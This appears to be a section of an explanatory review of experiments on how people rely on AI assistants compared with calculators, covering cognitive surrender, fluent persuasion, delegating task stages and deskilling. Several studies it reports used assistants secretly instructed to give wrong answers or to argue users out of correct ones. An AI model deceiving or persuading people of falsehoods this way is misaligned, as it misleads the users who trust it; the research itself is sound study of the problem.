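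People with access to the assistant, a version of GPT-4o, could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question. In the third experiment, some participants also earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The table gives the share of correct answers.

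| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback (212 people) | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, pay and feedback (238 people) | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. The accuracy figures also include questions on which people did not consult it. If having the assistant available had no effect on those questions, its wrong answers must have lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 divided by 0.528) on the questions where people did consult it.

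Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They measure it by whether people followed wrong answers, but that is weak evidence of how hard anyone thought. People working without an assistant got more than half of the answers wrong, so some of those who followed the assistant would probably have said "10 cents" anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the assistant misled people.

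The assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged about 51 percent correct, compared with 46 percent for people without it. At these rates, an assistant that was right only 36 percent of the time would leave accuracy unchanged. The assistant's wrong answers did less harm than its right answers did good because many people make the same mistakes without it. This would not hold for a task that people usually get right by themselves. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, and confidence did not fall significantly among those who had received more wrong answers.

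Pay and feedback made people more likely to reject wrong answers. They rejected 42 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other group. But they also did much better on the one question they answered without an assistant, so a wrong assistant still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 in the other group. Each person gave only one unaided answer, so the difference between 19 and 12 could easily be chance. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per question made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers.

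### Does a fluent explanation hide the error?

People rejected a fifth of the chatbot's wrong answers in the first experiment. When the calculator's answers were off by 15 percent, students became suspicious of 7 to 21 percent of them. The measures differ, because students who ran a sum again were counted as suspicious even if they then accepted the answer. Still, these results don't suggest that people are much more gullible with chatbots than with calculators.

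The same habit does more harm with a chatbot, mainly because the chatbot makes more errors. Suppose someone catches a fifth of all errors with either tool. If she mistypes 5 of 1,000 sums on a calculator, she misses 4 wrong results, and if a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, she misses 80. (These rates are invented, and a chatbot's real error rate depends heavily on the model and the task.) Trusting the calculator, as the students with the rigged one did, works well outside the laboratory.

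Critics add that a rough estimate exposes large calculator errors, whereas a fluent wrong judgement leaves no such sign. Rounding would indeed have exposed the larger error in the division, because 12 × 1,240 is nearly 15,000, but most students evidently didn't try it. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating. Rounding would not have exposed the smaller error in the grandmother's age, since 2,000 − 1,940 is 60, exactly what the calculator displayed.

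The chatbot experiments don't really test the second half, because people could have detected the wrong answers. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Anyone could check this in a few seconds, however well the assistant explained its answer. Both experiments therefore show people failing to use quick checks. People are unlikely to do better with an essay grade or a divided appeal, where no such check exists, but neither experiment included a question of that kind.

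Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested more directly whether conversation with the assistant makes a difference. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then received advice on five of them. The fifth piece of advice always contradicted a correct answer that the student had been very sure of, with 95 percent confidence on average. Some students discussed the question with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to persuade them. Others saw only a line naming the supposedly correct answer, much as a calculator displays a number. After the conversation, 42 percent of students changed their answer, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only the line.

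This is good evidence that a wrong answer is more persuasive when a chatbot argues for it. It doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the chatbot could also reply to objections. Unlike ordinary chatbots, it was also instructed to mislead its users. People who knew something about a question could still detect some errors. In first conversations, when students were very confident about the question, the assistant won 84 percent of disagreements when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. When students were unsure, as people usually are when they consult a chatbot, being right gave the assistant no detectable advantage.

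Jones and colleagues also varied whether students learned the correct answer after each question. With this feedback, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 67 percent of students on the fifth question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the accurate assistant and 48 percent for the inaccurate one, a difference that could be due to chance. So feedback probably helped people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment more than money did. LaCour and colleagues offered a prize without feedback, and it did not make students more suspicious.

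People can get immediate feedback on a quiz answer, but not on most of the judgements they might hand over to a model. Someone who takes insulin based on a model's estimate from a photograph of her meal sees the effect hours later, when exercise or an earlier meal may also have affected her blood sugar. A litigant never finds out what the correct decision was. The model's confidence is a poor substitute for feedback, as the meal estimates showed.

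### Three stages of a task

Voinea and colleagues divide a task done with a tool into *input* (framing the problem and choosing what to enter), *transformation* (turning the input into a result) and *output* (interpreting and checking the result). A calculator takes over only the transformation, as in their restaurant bill example, but a language model can take over all three stages.

Suppose Nadia wants to know whether to buy a monthly train pass for $180 or pay $5.50 for each trip. She often works from home and goes to the office only 12 days a month. She could work it out with a calculator or ask a chatbot whether commuters should buy the pass.

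| Stage | With a calculator | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Nadia counts two trips on each of 12 days | The model assumes two trips on each of 21 working days |
| Transformation | 2 × 12 × 5.50 = 132 | 2 × 21 × 5.50 = 231 |
| Output | Nadia sees that the pass costs $48 more, and decides whether weekend trips would make up for it | The model recommends the pass because it saves $51 |

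The model's arithmetic is right, so checking the multiplication would not reveal the mistake. Nadia would have to ask how many days the model had assumed, which returns her to the input stage she had handed over. A good chatbot might mention the assumption or ask her about it first. If she had asked it to multiply 2 by 12 by 5.50, she would have used it as a calculator. The number of stages a language model takes over therefore depends on the request as well as the tool.

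People who keep the first and last stages don't necessarily do them well. LaCour and colleagues included one problem on which their calculator worked properly. Students in the second experiment had to simplify −5.25², which by convention means squaring 5.25 first and then applying the minus sign. Only 7 out of 120 got it right. Most entered 5.25 × 5.25, and nearly all of them gave a positive answer, apparently thinking that the minus signs would cancel. A current language model would very likely have handled the whole problem better than these students. But someone who frames a problem herself at least knows which assumptions she made, and Nadia would probably remember that she works from home.

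### What delegation does to skill

Students with higher numeracy were better at catching the calculator's errors, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting the chatbot's. If handing work to a tool weakens such skills, people may also become worse at noticing when the tool is wrong.

The evidence on calculators is fairly reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that calculators improved schoolchildren's basic skills in every grade except the fourth. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, used a similar method on 53 studies, and published further analyses in 2003 and 2006. Li and Ma (2010) covered 46 studies of computers in maths lessons, with 36,793 learners, but these bear on calculators only indirectly.

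Voinea and colleagues describe the effects in the 1986, 2003, 2006 and 2010 analyses as small to moderate and mostly positive. Students gained most when teachers designed lessons around the calculator and allowed it in the exam. When students practised with calculators but took the exam without them, they gained little, though the practice did no harm. But many of the underlying studies date from the 1980s and 1990s. LaCour and colleagues mention newer research in which people who used calculators more had weaker maths skills, although weaker students may rely on calculators more.

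Experiments with language models have produced conflicting results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 secondary-school students practised maths either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with access did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes two further sets of experiments. In one, people gave up sooner and did worse on maths and reading tasks immediately after brief help from AI. In the other, programmers who learned an unfamiliar software library with AI knew it less well afterwards.

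Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. A week later the advantage was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students with AI access had broken the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. But the average gain across 14 other studies is similar, at 0.19, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29.

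Part of the explanation may be which stages of the work students handed to the AI. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and found that 61 percent of those who used AI had it explain things or otherwise work with them, while 9 percent had it do the work for them. Essays by the 9 percent were 1.5 standard deviations better than those by students without AI, but the advantage had vanished a week later, when everyone wrote without AI. The comparison is weak because this group probably had fewer than ten members and students chose how to use the AI.

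Experiments that randomly choose which students to steer towards a particular way of using AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered learners towards using the same AI tool as an aid rather than a substitute. In four, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam results.

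Two more experiments suggest that the kind of help matters. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), access to a language model during practice had no significant effect on a later test taken without it. But participants who received feedback designed to make them reflect on their thinking had the model solve fewer problems and did better on that test. Rewarding effort had no significant effect on either outcome. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students who used a model with guidance scored 23 points higher on one quiz taken without help than students who had no model. They scored 14 points higher on the final exam, but the uncertainty ranged from 3 points lower to 31 points higher.

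In the calculator research, the benefit also depended on how teachers used the tool. The main difference is that a calculator does the arithmetic while students practise setting up problems, whereas a chatbot can easily do the work the lesson is supposed to teach.

Most of these experiments were short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* covers nearly three years of data from a commercial learning platform and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. It bases this on comparisons between problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot and problems that are not, and between supervised and unsupervised work, rather than on a randomised experiment.

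Learning a new skill is also different from keeping one, and keeping one is what matters for an experienced judge or dietitian who starts to rely on a model. The closest evidence is a 2025 study from several hospitals, cited by Shaw and Nave, in which doctors became worse at unaided colonoscopy after they began working with an AI system. That system analysed images and was not a language model, and the study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline.
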